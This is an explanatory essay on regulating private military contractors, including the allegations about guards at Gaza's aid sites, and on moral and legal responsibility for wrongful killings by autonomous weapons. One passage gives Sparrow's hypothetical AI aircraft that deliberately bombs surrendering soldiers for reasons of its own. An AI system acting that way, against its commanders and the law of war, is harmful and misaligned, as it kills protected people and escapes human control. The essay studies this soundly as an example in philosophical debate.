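The association can investigate a company, tell it what to fix, and suspend or expel it. In the year to October 2025 it received nine complaints against security companies and turned down nine more because they concerned other kinds of organisation. It had seven active compliance concerns and ended no memberships. Nine complaints is very few for companies working in 106 territories. The members may behave well, but many people who live near a guarded mine or checkpoint have probably never heard of the association.

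The association's first field-based review was at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania in December 2024, eight months after UN experts wrote about alleged human rights violations there. The association talked to guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the certified company that guarded the mine. It did not investigate police conduct. It gave its detailed report to the security company and the mine's owner, Barrick, but published only a summary in its annual report. Keeping the details private may encourage companies to cooperate, but it makes the conclusion hard for anyone else to check.

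The association is also limited by its finances. It spent about two million Swiss francs in 2024 and lost about 266,000. Nearly two fifths of its income came from fees paid by the companies it oversees, which is a reason to worry about its independence, though no single company pays enough to matter much. The American government's contribution fell by almost half between 2023 and 2024, and the United States is not among the funders listed for 2025, although it kept its seat on the board.

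Expulsion hurts a company only if its clients insist on membership. Some do, and the association's staff told the board in April 2026 that tender requirements were driving most of its growth, especially in Iraq and Somalia. Swiss embassies in dangerous places may hire only members, and the FDFA says this has persuaded several companies to join. But a certified company can subcontract the work to a smaller firm, and the association's staff said it still had to strengthen oversight of subcontractors.

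### National laws in Switzerland and South Africa

National laws can bind companies that would not join a code voluntarily. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), in force since 2015, applies to companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland or control such companies from there. They must sign the Code of Conduct and declare each planned activity to the foreign ministry, and they may not begin the activity until the ministry responds, normally within fourteen days. If the ministry has doubts, it opens a review. It must ban work that would conflict with Swiss neutrality, foreign policy or international law, and it must ban companies from using untrained personnel.

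The Act forbids direct participation in hostilities abroad. Nobody may recruit, train or supply people for it from Switzerland, and Swiss residents working for a company covered by the Act may not take part themselves. The penalty is up to three years in prison, and the authorities can dissolve the company. The Swiss government can exempt a company from some of the Act's other restrictions if the national interest clearly requires it, but not from this ban. Prosecutors do not have to prove a fighter's motive or compare salaries, so the Act avoids most of the difficulties of Article 47.

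In 2025, 21 companies filed 82 declarations. The ministry opened one review, which was still unfinished at the end of the year, and banned nothing. It had opened between 16 and 26 reviews a year from 2017 to 2019, but no more than three in any year since. An amendment in 2021 narrowed the kinds of military support that companies must declare, but the number of reviews had already dropped to three in 2020. Companies may have learned which jobs the ministry would question, or the ministry may have become less strict.

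Criminal enforcement does happen, but rarely. In 2025 Swiss prosecutors penalised one person for failing to declare an activity, two years after the ministry filed the complaint, and dropped the case against two others. The ministry filed two new criminal complaints that year, one of them partly over possible direct participation in hostilities.

South Africa's Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 was largely a response to Executive Outcomes, a company of former South African soldiers that had fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. The Act bans taking part in an armed conflict for private gain and requires government permission for other military help abroad, such as training or logistics. Executive Outcomes closed within months of the Act's passage.

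The South African law has led to few convictions, and most of those followed guilty pleas. The best-known defendant is Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, who admitted in 2005 to helping finance a helicopter for an attempted coup in Equatorial Guinea. He received a three-million-rand fine and a suspended sentence. In 2007 a court in Pretoria acquitted eight men accused of joining the same plot. Thousands of South Africans worked as guards in Iraq, apparently often without permission. Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but years later the government had still not brought it into force.

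### The UN's draft

A treaty could require every member state to have such a law. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group in 2017 to draft international rules on private military contractors, and renewed its mandate in 2020 and 2023. The mandate leaves open whether the rules should be binding. The group is to work on a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", according to the mandate as quoted in a report on its third session, UN (2022).

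ICoCA took part in the sixth session, in April 2025, when governments discussed a revised fourth draft (ICoCA, 2025). A fifth draft existed by December, and Mosidze (2025) critiques its treatment of weapons in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*. The group discussed a revised fifth draft at its seventh session, in 2026, according to Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*. Privacy International wants the text to protect privacy, because contractors increasingly use surveillance technology. Governments would still have to accept a finished text, and it is a bad precedent that so many did not join the 1989 convention.

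### Do contract terms change how contractors behave?

Better contracts would be a much quicker remedy than a treaty, if they worked. In *Private military and security companies, contract structure, market competition, and violence* (2019), the political scientist Benjamin Tkach tested this with data from Iraq. Tkach starts from the conflict between companies, which want to maximise profit, and their clients, which want as much service as possible for little money. Clients can respond by rewarding good performance or threatening to hire a rival. The study found that violence was more likely where contracts lacked performance incentives, even if the company had competitors. A lack of competitors had a similar but smaller effect.

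Tkach (2020), in *Private military and security companies, corporate structure, and levels of violence*, compared civilian casualties across Iraq's provinces from 2004 to 2007. Casualties were more likely where privately owned companies worked, while companies listed on a stock exchange made no difference. Tkach's explanation is that listed companies are easier for clients to monitor because they have to publish more about their contracts and performance. The quality of the monitoring seems to matter too, since *Managerial capacity in conflict environments* links fewer civilian casualties to officials with management experience and good networks.

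These results may not reflect contractors' own conduct, because a province's civilian casualties include people killed by insurgents, militias and soldiers. *Corporate Security and Conflict Outcomes*, a dissertation on the same war, also measures violence by insurgent attacks and civilian casualties. If clients sent certain kinds of company to the most dangerous provinces, or had to offer them easier terms to go there, those companies and terms would appear to cause violence that was already there. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it. Iraq also had only 18 provinces at the time, and results from one unusual war may not apply to others.

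Counting abuses directly would be better. *Market Competition, Effectiveness and Ethical Standards of Private Military Contractors* (Radziszewski, 2020) reports that listed companies were linked to only 13 per cent of human rights abuses by contractors in Iraq between 2003 and 2019. But that figure means little unless we know what share of the work those companies did. If they employed a tenth of the guards, for example, their record was slightly worse than average.

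Radziszewski also argues that governments should divide the work in a war zone among several companies, because rivals watch each other and may report abuses. American contractors confirmed in interviews that such pressure exists. *Private Militaries and the Security Industry in Civil Wars* (Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski, 2020) finds that major civil wars between 1990 and 2008 tended to end sooner when several companies were helping the government, even after allowing for the additional manpower. This is some statistical evidence that competition makes companies more effective, but it does not show that their guards shoot fewer bystanders.

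Companies also differ greatly in ways that contract terms are unlikely to explain. The State Department used three companies to protect its diplomats in Iraq under the same umbrella contract. In October 2007 the staff of a House committee counted 195 incidents since 2005 in which Blackwater's guards had fired their weapons, more than the other two combined. Blackwater worked in Baghdad, which was especially dangerous, but its own habits and supervision probably mattered too.

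### Prevention and its limits

This kind of regulation is attractive because it can work before anyone gets shot. A client can ask for training records, test how well guards shoot and replace them after the first careless incident, without having to prove a crime or find a court with jurisdiction. Even a complaint that would fail in court can be a good reason not to renew a contract.

But a voluntary code binds only those who join, and a national law covers only companies and people with some link to the country. NDU Press (2019) argued that the market had shifted from companies like Blackwater to ones like the Wagner Group. Mali's government, for example, was not going to require Wagner to be certified. Clients that do require certification were probably more careful than average already, so some of the code's apparent success may come from separating good companies from bad ones, not from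 improving them. Some companies joined only to keep or win business from Swiss embassies, which is evidence of a more useful effect, but it is less clear how much those companies changed after joining.

Radziszewski, who favours market pressure, concedes that certification does not guarantee that a company will keep its promises once it has the contract. Someone has to check, and war zones often have too few people qualified to do it. ICoCA also admits in its annual report that prosecutions of companies over abuses by their security providers have rarely succeeded, and that most victims are left without a remedy.

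### The guards at Gaza's aid sites

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a new private American organisation registered in Delaware, began handing out food in Gaza with Israel's backing. It bypassed the UN system, which did not use armed guards. It used one company, Safe Reach Solutions, to run the sites and another, UG Solutions, to hire several hundred guards. The US government pledged $30 million to the foundation in June.

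Two of the guards told the Associated Press that colleagues had used live ammunition, stun grenades and pepper spray at nearly every distribution, even when there was no threat. Its report *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025) describes a video in which, after at least 15 shots, one man says "I think you hit one" and another cheers. The video does not show who was shooting or at what. The guard who filmed it said he saw a colleague fire towards people leaving with food, and then saw a man about 60 yards away drop to the ground.

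Other evidence supports parts of this account. Two audio experts found live gunfire in the videos, mostly within 50 to 60 metres of the microphone. Internal messages recorded 37 stun grenades and 60 cans of pepper spray at a single distribution. An internal report by Safe Reach Solutions recorded injuries at 31 per cent of distributions over two weeks in June, without giving their cause. None of this proves that a guard killed anyone. Gaza's Health Ministry and witnesses said several hundred people had died on the roads to the sites, but Palestinians mostly blamed Israeli troops for those deaths.

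The allegations about preparation are the most relevant to contracts and codes. The two guards allege that some of the men had been recruited by email only days before, that nobody tested whether they could handle a gun safely, and that they received draft rules on the use of force three days after distributions had begun. A client that applied the Code of Conduct would have insisted on proper recruitment, weapons testing and rules on the use of force before the sites opened.

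The companies disputed much of this. UG Solutions said it checked its recruits' backgrounds and weapons skills. Safe Reach Solutions said that guards had fired live rounds into the ground in the early days to control crowds, and that nobody had been seriously injured. The Associated Press' *Organization denies AP report* reports that the foundation called the claims "categorically false", citing its own investigation, and attributed the gunfire to Israeli troops outside the immediate vicinity of the sites. An Israeli army spokesman replied that the army was not in or near the sites. The foundation had also removed a guard seen shouting in one video.

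In principle, several authorities could have investigated. Israel controlled the area, so it was best placed to secure evidence and question the guards. The US Justice Department could consider charges under the federal war crimes law, which covers Americans abroad. MEJA would be a poor fit because the guards worked for a private foundation rather than a federal agency, and a government grant probably does not change that. The International Criminal Court can try war crimes committed in Gaza because Palestine is a member, though the United States and Israel reject its jurisdiction. ICoCA can deal only with companies that have joined it, and a private foundation is free to hire companies that have not.

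The foundation had a branch in Geneva, which gave Switzerland a possible role. On 20 and 21 May 2025, just before the first site opened, TRIAL International, a Swiss human rights organisation, asked the authorities to check whether the foundation was complying with Swiss law, including the law on security services. The foreign ministry replied that it was examining whether the foundation had to file a declaration, according to Arab News' *Swiss authorities exploring probe into Gaza aid group*. The supervisor of foundations said it could not check whether the foundation was following its own statutes until the foundation had started its activities.

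TRIAL International's *Gaza Humanitarian Foundation’s Swiss Branch Given 30 Days to Comply with Swiss Law* (2025) complained that by late June the ministry had still not commented on whether the foundation was complying with the security law. The Algemeiner's *Switzerland Moves to Close Gaza Humanitarian Foundation’s Geneva Office Over Legal Irregularities* reports that the foundation told the supervisor it had never been active in Switzerland and intended to dissolve the branch. According to Swissinfo, the supervisor then ordered the branch's dissolution because it had no Swiss address or representative. The order had nothing to do with how the guards had behaved, and it did not affect the American organisation that ran the sites.

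News Central's *Geneva Orders Closure of Gaza Humanitarian Foundation* reports that lawyers for seven families announced they would continue legal proceedings against the foundation's members. The families say the foundation's guards killed their relatives. The foundation ended its operations in November 2025. In February 2026 UG Solutions said it had sent proposals to the US-led Board of Peace, which was set up to oversee Gaza after the ceasefire, according to a report reposted by Isenberg (2026) in *US firm that secured aid sites talking with administration about new role*. The report adds that the company had been looking for Arabic-speaking contractors with combat experience. If the board hires the company, the board can write weapons tests, rules on the use of force and outside investigations into the contract before any guard arrives.

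## Is anyone morally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly?

Somebody is usually morally responsible. If an army fields a weapon it has barely tested, or an officer sends one into a crowded market, the people who made those decisions are to blame for the deaths that follow. Philosophers disagree about cases in which everybody took proper care and the weapon still killed someone it should not have. Some think nobody is responsible for such a death, and that armies should therefore not use these weapons. Others think somebody is responsible, or that it matters less than it seems if nobody is.

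A person can be morally responsible for a wrongful killing in two senses. They are blameworthy if others may fairly resent or punish them for it, and answerable if others may fairly demand that they explain it, even if they have a good explanation. Neither is the same as legal liability, since a court may convict someone who is not morally to blame or acquit someone who is.

### Machines that learn

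Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. By this standard, we can work out who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, which candles are not supposed to do, the manufacturer is responsible.

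Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a rover on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on data the rover had gathered itself. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

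Two technical points support the argument. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units, so nobody can inspect it and list what it has and hasn't learned. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error in the environment where it operates, so better engineering cannot remove all its errors. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

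This argument is more convincing about particular acts than about kinds of acts. Even if nobody could have known that the rover would drive into that particular hole, anyone could have known that a rover that learns from experience would sometimes get stuck. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. Much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

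Matthias also accepts that ordinary accidents can leave nobody responsible. If a technician loses a rover while steering it remotely through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, the technician is not to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that such accidents will become much more common as people depend more on learning machines.

### The case against autonomous weapons

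Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not misidentified them. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that it wants revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument can be set out like this:

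1. An army may use a weapon only if there is typically somebody whom it is fair to hold responsible for the deaths that the weapon causes.
2. For an autonomous weapon, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself.
3. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible, unless they were negligent.
4. It is unfair to hold the officer responsible for choices that the machine made.
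5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
6. So there is typically nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible, and armies may not use such weapons.

The first premise comes from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how it is permissible to fight. Sparrow thinks we owe even our enemies the respect of having someone accept responsibility for killing them. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them. Sparrow objects to weapons that by their nature usually leave nobody responsible, which is partly why he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong. But he does not demand a culprit for every death, since accidents happen in war.

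He gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

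The officer is a more obvious candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for existing autonomous weapons, but he thinks blaming the officer becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. In his view, the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

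Holding a machine responsible implies that we could punish it, which requires that it can suffer in a way that matters to us morally. Destroying a robot that felt nothing would not satisfy a grieving relative. A robot that could suffer in that way would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from dying. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the lack of anyone to punish as the core of the objection.

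Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do. The children are not fully responsible for their actions, and their commanders do not fully control them. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop this requirement because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam the communication links. Even with human approval, a version of the problem would remain if a pilot approved an attack because a computer had wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile.

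The argument depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, describes a distinction by the legal scholar Neha Jain. A strongly autonomous robot acts for reasons of its own, while an emergently autonomous robot has no such reasons but adapts to its surroundings in ways that are hard to predict. The aircraft that wants revenge is strongly autonomous, and the fourth premise is plausible for it. Real weapons are at most emergently autonomous, and Sparrow himself says that if unpredictability is the only problem, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. His argument is therefore much weaker against the weapons that armies are buying than against strongly autonomous ones.

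### Does the commander lack control?

Several replies reject the fourth premise. One uses a more careful definition of control, on which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether it attacks a particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it would have picked another truck or none. But the commander does control whether it might attack anything in the region at all, and so controls the risk.

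This seems right, and it is enough to show that commanders are responsible for something, but it is less clear that they are responsible for the death. Suppose two officers give the same order in the same conditions, but only one officer's weapon kills a civilian. Both took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one should be more to blame. Yet most people would feel that only one of them has to answer for a death.

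Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the comparison with child soldiers. Their example is the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. In their view, the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were undoubtedly responsible for the killings these children carried out. They argue that people who give dangerous tools to someone who is not competent to use them are responsible for the results, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

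They accept that similar gaps in responsibility can arise elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If we assume that their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys or sent them out to kill, as an army does with its weapons, so this reply weakens both the third and fourth premises.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the problem can be solved within the chain of command. This challenges how the second premise lists the candidates, because several people at different levels may share responsibility, rather than one officer holding all of it. Some recent work also suggests that collective responsibility could help. Sharing works well if, for example, a general approved too wide an area of operations and a colonel ignored complaints about it. It helps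 less if everyone acted reasonably, because there is no blame to share.

Another approach is to give commanders more knowledge and control before the weapon is switched on. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that people cannot properly supervise a system that acts too fast, one that does almost nothing for weeks, or many systems at once. She proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would first work through simulations, slowed down or sped up so that a person can follow them, and then record what they authorise the weapon to do.

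Such a directive would make it much harder for a commander to say afterwards that the weapon's behaviour had nothing to do with them. But it can cover only what the simulations include. Devitt leaves open whether these systems will be predictable enough, and concedes that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges later.

### How much risk may an army impose?

Simpson and Müller also reject the first premise. They compare weapons with bridges. An engineer designs a bridge to meet a required standard, which might specify temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees and vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible,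 because the money needed to make it strong enough to survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For some products, we can tell whether they meet it only by looking at many cases. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand, one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets the standard. Similarly, a single mistake by a weapon might not show whether the weapon meets its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller accept that some civilians may then die without anyone being blameworthy, and they think this can be permissible.

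They set two conditions. First, civilians on the enemy's side must face a lower risk of being unjustly killed by an army that includes the weapons than by an army made up only of humans. Second, the risk from the army with the weapons must be as low as is technologically feasible. Similarly, villagers below a dam have no complaint about the new danger it poses if it makes them less likely to drown overall. Saving the attacking side's soldiers would not be enough if the weapons made civilians less safe.

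This is a better test than asking whether someone is to blame for each death, because it protects the people who might die. But it is hard to apply. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while the meaning of reasonable care for AI is still disputed. Another difficulty is that weapons that put no soldiers at risk may make governments readier to fight, so more civilians could die overall even if each war is safer for them. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and do not try to answer it.

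Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in narrowly restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged. His main objection there is that such weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He says the strongest form of this objection requires us to think of the robot as doing the killing. If the commander kills by means of the robot, what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention, though Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a ban. That second view would also make it easier to say who is responsible for a wrongful killing, since the commander is an obvious candidate.

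### Groups, companies and other candidates

The second premise leaves out organisations. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a group can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgment. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company. Blaming only individuals would miss part of what went wrong, because the danger came from how the company worked as a whole. Christian List, who wrote a book on group agency with Pettit, has since compared AI systems with groups, because both can act without being human.

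A defence ministry or a weapons manufacturer could meet Pettit's conditions. Blaming the organisation makes sense where many small failures add up to a serious one, such as when each department assumes that another has tested the weapon in fog. It doesn't identify anyone to blame where the organisation also acted reasonably. It also may not satisfy the victims. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, notes that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not satisfied with fines for their companies.

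In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no such gap because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Holding someone responsible covers several practices, including judging their character, asking for their reasons and demanding that they change. If one of these has no suitable target, others may. This challenges the step from the first five premises to the conclusion, and to some extent the fifth premise, since people can correct a machine even if they cannot punish it. Tigard is right that blame is only one of these practices, but correcting a machine does not give a bereaved family what an apology from a person might.

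Peter Königs takes nearly the opposite view, accepting that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but arguing that these gaps need not be a problem. Like Simpson and Müller, he therefore rejects the first premise. Whether he is right depends on what is left undone when no one is responsible. That is harder to identify if a government compensates the victim's family, explains what happened and fixes the weapon.

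### The desire to punish

Danaher makes a narrower claim than Sparrow, that there would be nobody to punish. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But robots do not deserve punishment, and often their makers will not either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. The result is a "retribution gap" between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves.

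The evidence for the first step comes from psychology experiments. People punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and the punishments they choose depend more on how blameworthy the offender was than on what would deter others. Danaher is mainly interested in everyday robots such as driverless cars, and he does not object to their use. He separates punishment from compensation. Rules that make companies pay without proof of fault, or public insurance funds, could compensate victims fairly easily but would not give them anyone to blame.

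Danaher accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, but he expects the unmet desire to punish to cause trouble. People may blame a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and seek revenge themselves. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at driverless vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher adds that the gap could also help those who want criminal justice to focus on reducing harm instead of giving people what they deserve.

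The risk of scapegoating is probably greater in the armed forces, where a government under pressure can easily find a junior operator who was on duty to blame. Blaming the operator would be unjust even if it calmed the public, and it would distract from whoever decided to buy the weapon.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the debate is confused because people use "responsibility" for different things. They distinguish four gaps:

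- In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame for a harm, because AI made it harder for the people involved to foresee or control what happened.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to others. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for what public officials have decided. This can happen because the government has outsourced the software to a company that will not reveal how it works.
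- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Soldiers might know the law but have too little training to use a new weapon lawfully, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors.

The first three gaps concern something that has already happened, while the fourth concerns duties people have beforehand. None of them requires a machine that learns. A large bureaucracy can produce a culpability gap with ordinary computers and many people who each contribute a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise Matthias and Sparrow for treating the culpability gap as both new and insoluble, and Simpson and Müller for underestimating what is new about AI. They recommend designing the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, so that it responds to the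 relevant human reasons and abilities. They call this "meaningful human control".

A remedy for one of these gaps may leave another open. Making a minister resign over a bad strike might satisfy the demand for blame without explaining why the strike happened, and a full public explanation might show that nobody was to blame.

### A tested weapon kills a family

Suppose an army develops a drone that attacks military trucks without anyone approving each strike. In tests, it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military truck. Experienced human crews doing the same job mistake three in a thousand. Independent inspectors have confirmed these figures, and the engineers have found no feasible way to lower the drone's error rate. The commander uses the drone only in the kind of terrain where the army tested it. During a campaign, it encounters 2,000 civilian vehicles and destroys one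 carrying a family to market. Investigators find no defect and no broken rule.

The army could have predicted almost everything about this death except who would die. At that error rate, it should have expected about two wrongful strikes, with about an 86 per cent chance of at least one if the errors are independent. With human crews, it should have expected about six. The army had measured and accepted the risk to which this family fell victim, whereas nobody knew about the fault in the sentry gun that killed the shepherd.

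On Matthias's account, whether anyone is responsible depends on how we describe the event. Nobody knew that the drone would attack this family, and nobody could have stopped it in time. But the army knew that the drone would probably kill somebody like them, and could have kept it on the ground.

Sparrow's premises give a similarly mixed result. The programmers disclosed the error rate, so on his view responsibility passes to those who deployed the drone. The drone made a mistake and did not act on reasons of its own, so the comparison with artillery applies. The commander is therefore responsible, and it no longer matters that the machine is not.

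The commander can explain why using the drone was reasonable and, if the explanation is good, may not be blameworthy. If the first premise requires somebody to be blameworthy, it rules out the drone, but it also rules out artillery whenever a carefully aimed shell kills a bystander. Sparrow does not want to ban artillery, so he should probably require only that somebody be answerable. The drone meets that requirement because the commander is answerable, so his argument fails against it, though it could still succeed against a machine that chose its own ends.

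For Simpson and Müller, blame depends on whether their two conditions hold. If a better camera would have halved the error rate and the ministry rejected it to save money, the ministry is to blame. If both conditions hold, nobody is to blame, and in their terms the army has infringed the family's right not to be attacked but has not violated it, because it was justified in taking the risk. The relatives could still reasonably expect compensation and an explanation from someone with the authority to give one.

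In terms of blame, then, the death is an accident, though a foreseen one. It becomes an accountability gap if the army refuses to explain its decision to approve the drone or nobody will admit to making it. That would be a gap in enforcement, since the people who approved the drone exist and could answer for it.

A gap of principle is also possible, but only in unusual circumstances. If the army knows the drone's error rate, somebody has accepted the risk. If it does not know the rate, using the drone is probably reckless, and somebody is to blame. The same is true if the drone continues to learn after its tests, because the results may no longer apply to it. But if everyone has good reason to trust an error rate that is wrong, and no reasonable test would have revealed the mistake, then nobody is responsible for the error, just as nobody may be responsible when a sound bridge collapses in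 an extraordinary flood.

### The same mistake by a soldier

If a soldier had made the same mistake, the commander's position would be much the same, because armies send soldiers to war knowing that some will misidentify civilians, even if nobody writes down the rate. The main difference is that the soldier might also be to blame. Investigators can ask what the soldier saw and whether a careful person would have fired. Some of the six expected mistakes by human crews would turn out to be negligent, and somebody could answer for those, but none of the drone's mistakes would be negligence by the drone itself.

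This makes the drone look worse than it is. If two of the six human mistakes were negligent, the other four would still be blameless, compared with two by the drone. The drone would then reduce even the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame. The comparison would change if most human mistakes were negligent, or if the drone were only slightly more accurate than the crews.

A soldier can also regret what happened. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander, and we would think badly of him if he did not. A soldier who killed the family by an honest mistake might feel something similar and tell the relatives so. The drone cannot, and the commander, who never saw the car, may feel it less strongly. This is a real loss, but it is hard to believe it would justify accepting four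 more wrongful strikes.

It may be easier to find out what happened when a drone kills than when a person does. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque because fear and faulty memory affect them. An AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, and this record can serve as evidence against a commander. The chapter argues that the more serious ethical problem is that such systems may not be predictable enough.

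Good records would help close enforcement gaps, for example by showing that an officer ignored a warning. But they may not fully explain the mistake, because a log can show that the drone classified the car as a military truck without showing why the network did so. A soldier can at least try to explain his mistake, though the explanation may be wrong or dishonest.

Mistakes by a machine are also more likely to repeat. The army can retrain or remove a soldier who misjudges a car, but if the drone misjudges cars with roof racks, every copy probably does too. After the first wrongful strike, the commander therefore has a new reason for doubt. If the army keeps flying the drones without finding out what went wrong, and a second family dies in the same way, its officers can no longer say that they acted reasonably.

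## Who could be convicted, sued or disciplined for it under present law?

A court would probably convict nobody for the deaths of the family whose car the drone misidentified as a military truck, and the relatives would have little chance of winning damages. Their government might have a claim against the state that sent the drone, and the army could discipline its own people if an inquiry found carelessness. The result would be very different if somebody had intended the deaths, and less certain if somebody had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

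### The operator and the commander

The person who activates an autonomous weapon helps to cause whatever it does next, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a war crimes conviction also requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. An officer who sends a weapon into a village to kill the people there is guilty of a war crime, just as if he had ordered soldiers to do it, but an officer who had no reason to expect the weapon to kill them is not.

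Recklessness falls between these two cases. An officer might know that a weapon often confuses buses with troop carriers and still send it to a road that both use. Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, expects cases like this to be far more common than deliberate massacres. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided", and lawyers disagree about whether this allows a court to convict someone who merely accepts a known risk. According to the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, recklessness is enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but ordinary negligence is not.

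Even if recklessness is enough, Ohlin sees a problem with how international law would label the crime. Most national systems distinguish murder from manslaughter, but international criminal law has no equivalent of manslaughter, so the reckless officer would be guilty of the same crime as one who wanted to kill the passengers. A judge could give a shorter sentence, but Ohlin thinks the conviction itself should show how serious the wrong was.

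National military law can fill part of this gap. American courts-martial, for example, can convict a soldier of involuntary manslaughter for culpable negligence, or of dereliction of duty for simple neglect. People debating autonomous weapons often overlook such charges because they concentrate on war crimes. A conviction still requires that somebody was careless and that a commander or prosecutor is willing to bring the case.

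### Why command responsibility stalls

Command responsibility covers superiors who let a killing happen without ordering it, so it may seem to suit an officer in charge of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives four reasons why it would usually fail:

- A machine can do the prohibited act, such as shooting someone who is surrendering, but it has no mens rea. There is then no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.
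- If one robot kills a civilian, it is unclear whether this puts the commander on notice about every robot of the same model, or about other kinds of mistake.
- Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- A programming error or a broken communications link can take away the commander's effective control.

Only the first reason applies in every case. The other three depend on the facts. For example, a commander who has read several reports of wrongful strikes by the same type of drone knows of the danger and can prevent it by grounding the drones. Command responsibility still does not apply, because no subordinate has committed a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly with a reckless attack, which raises the dispute about recklessness again.

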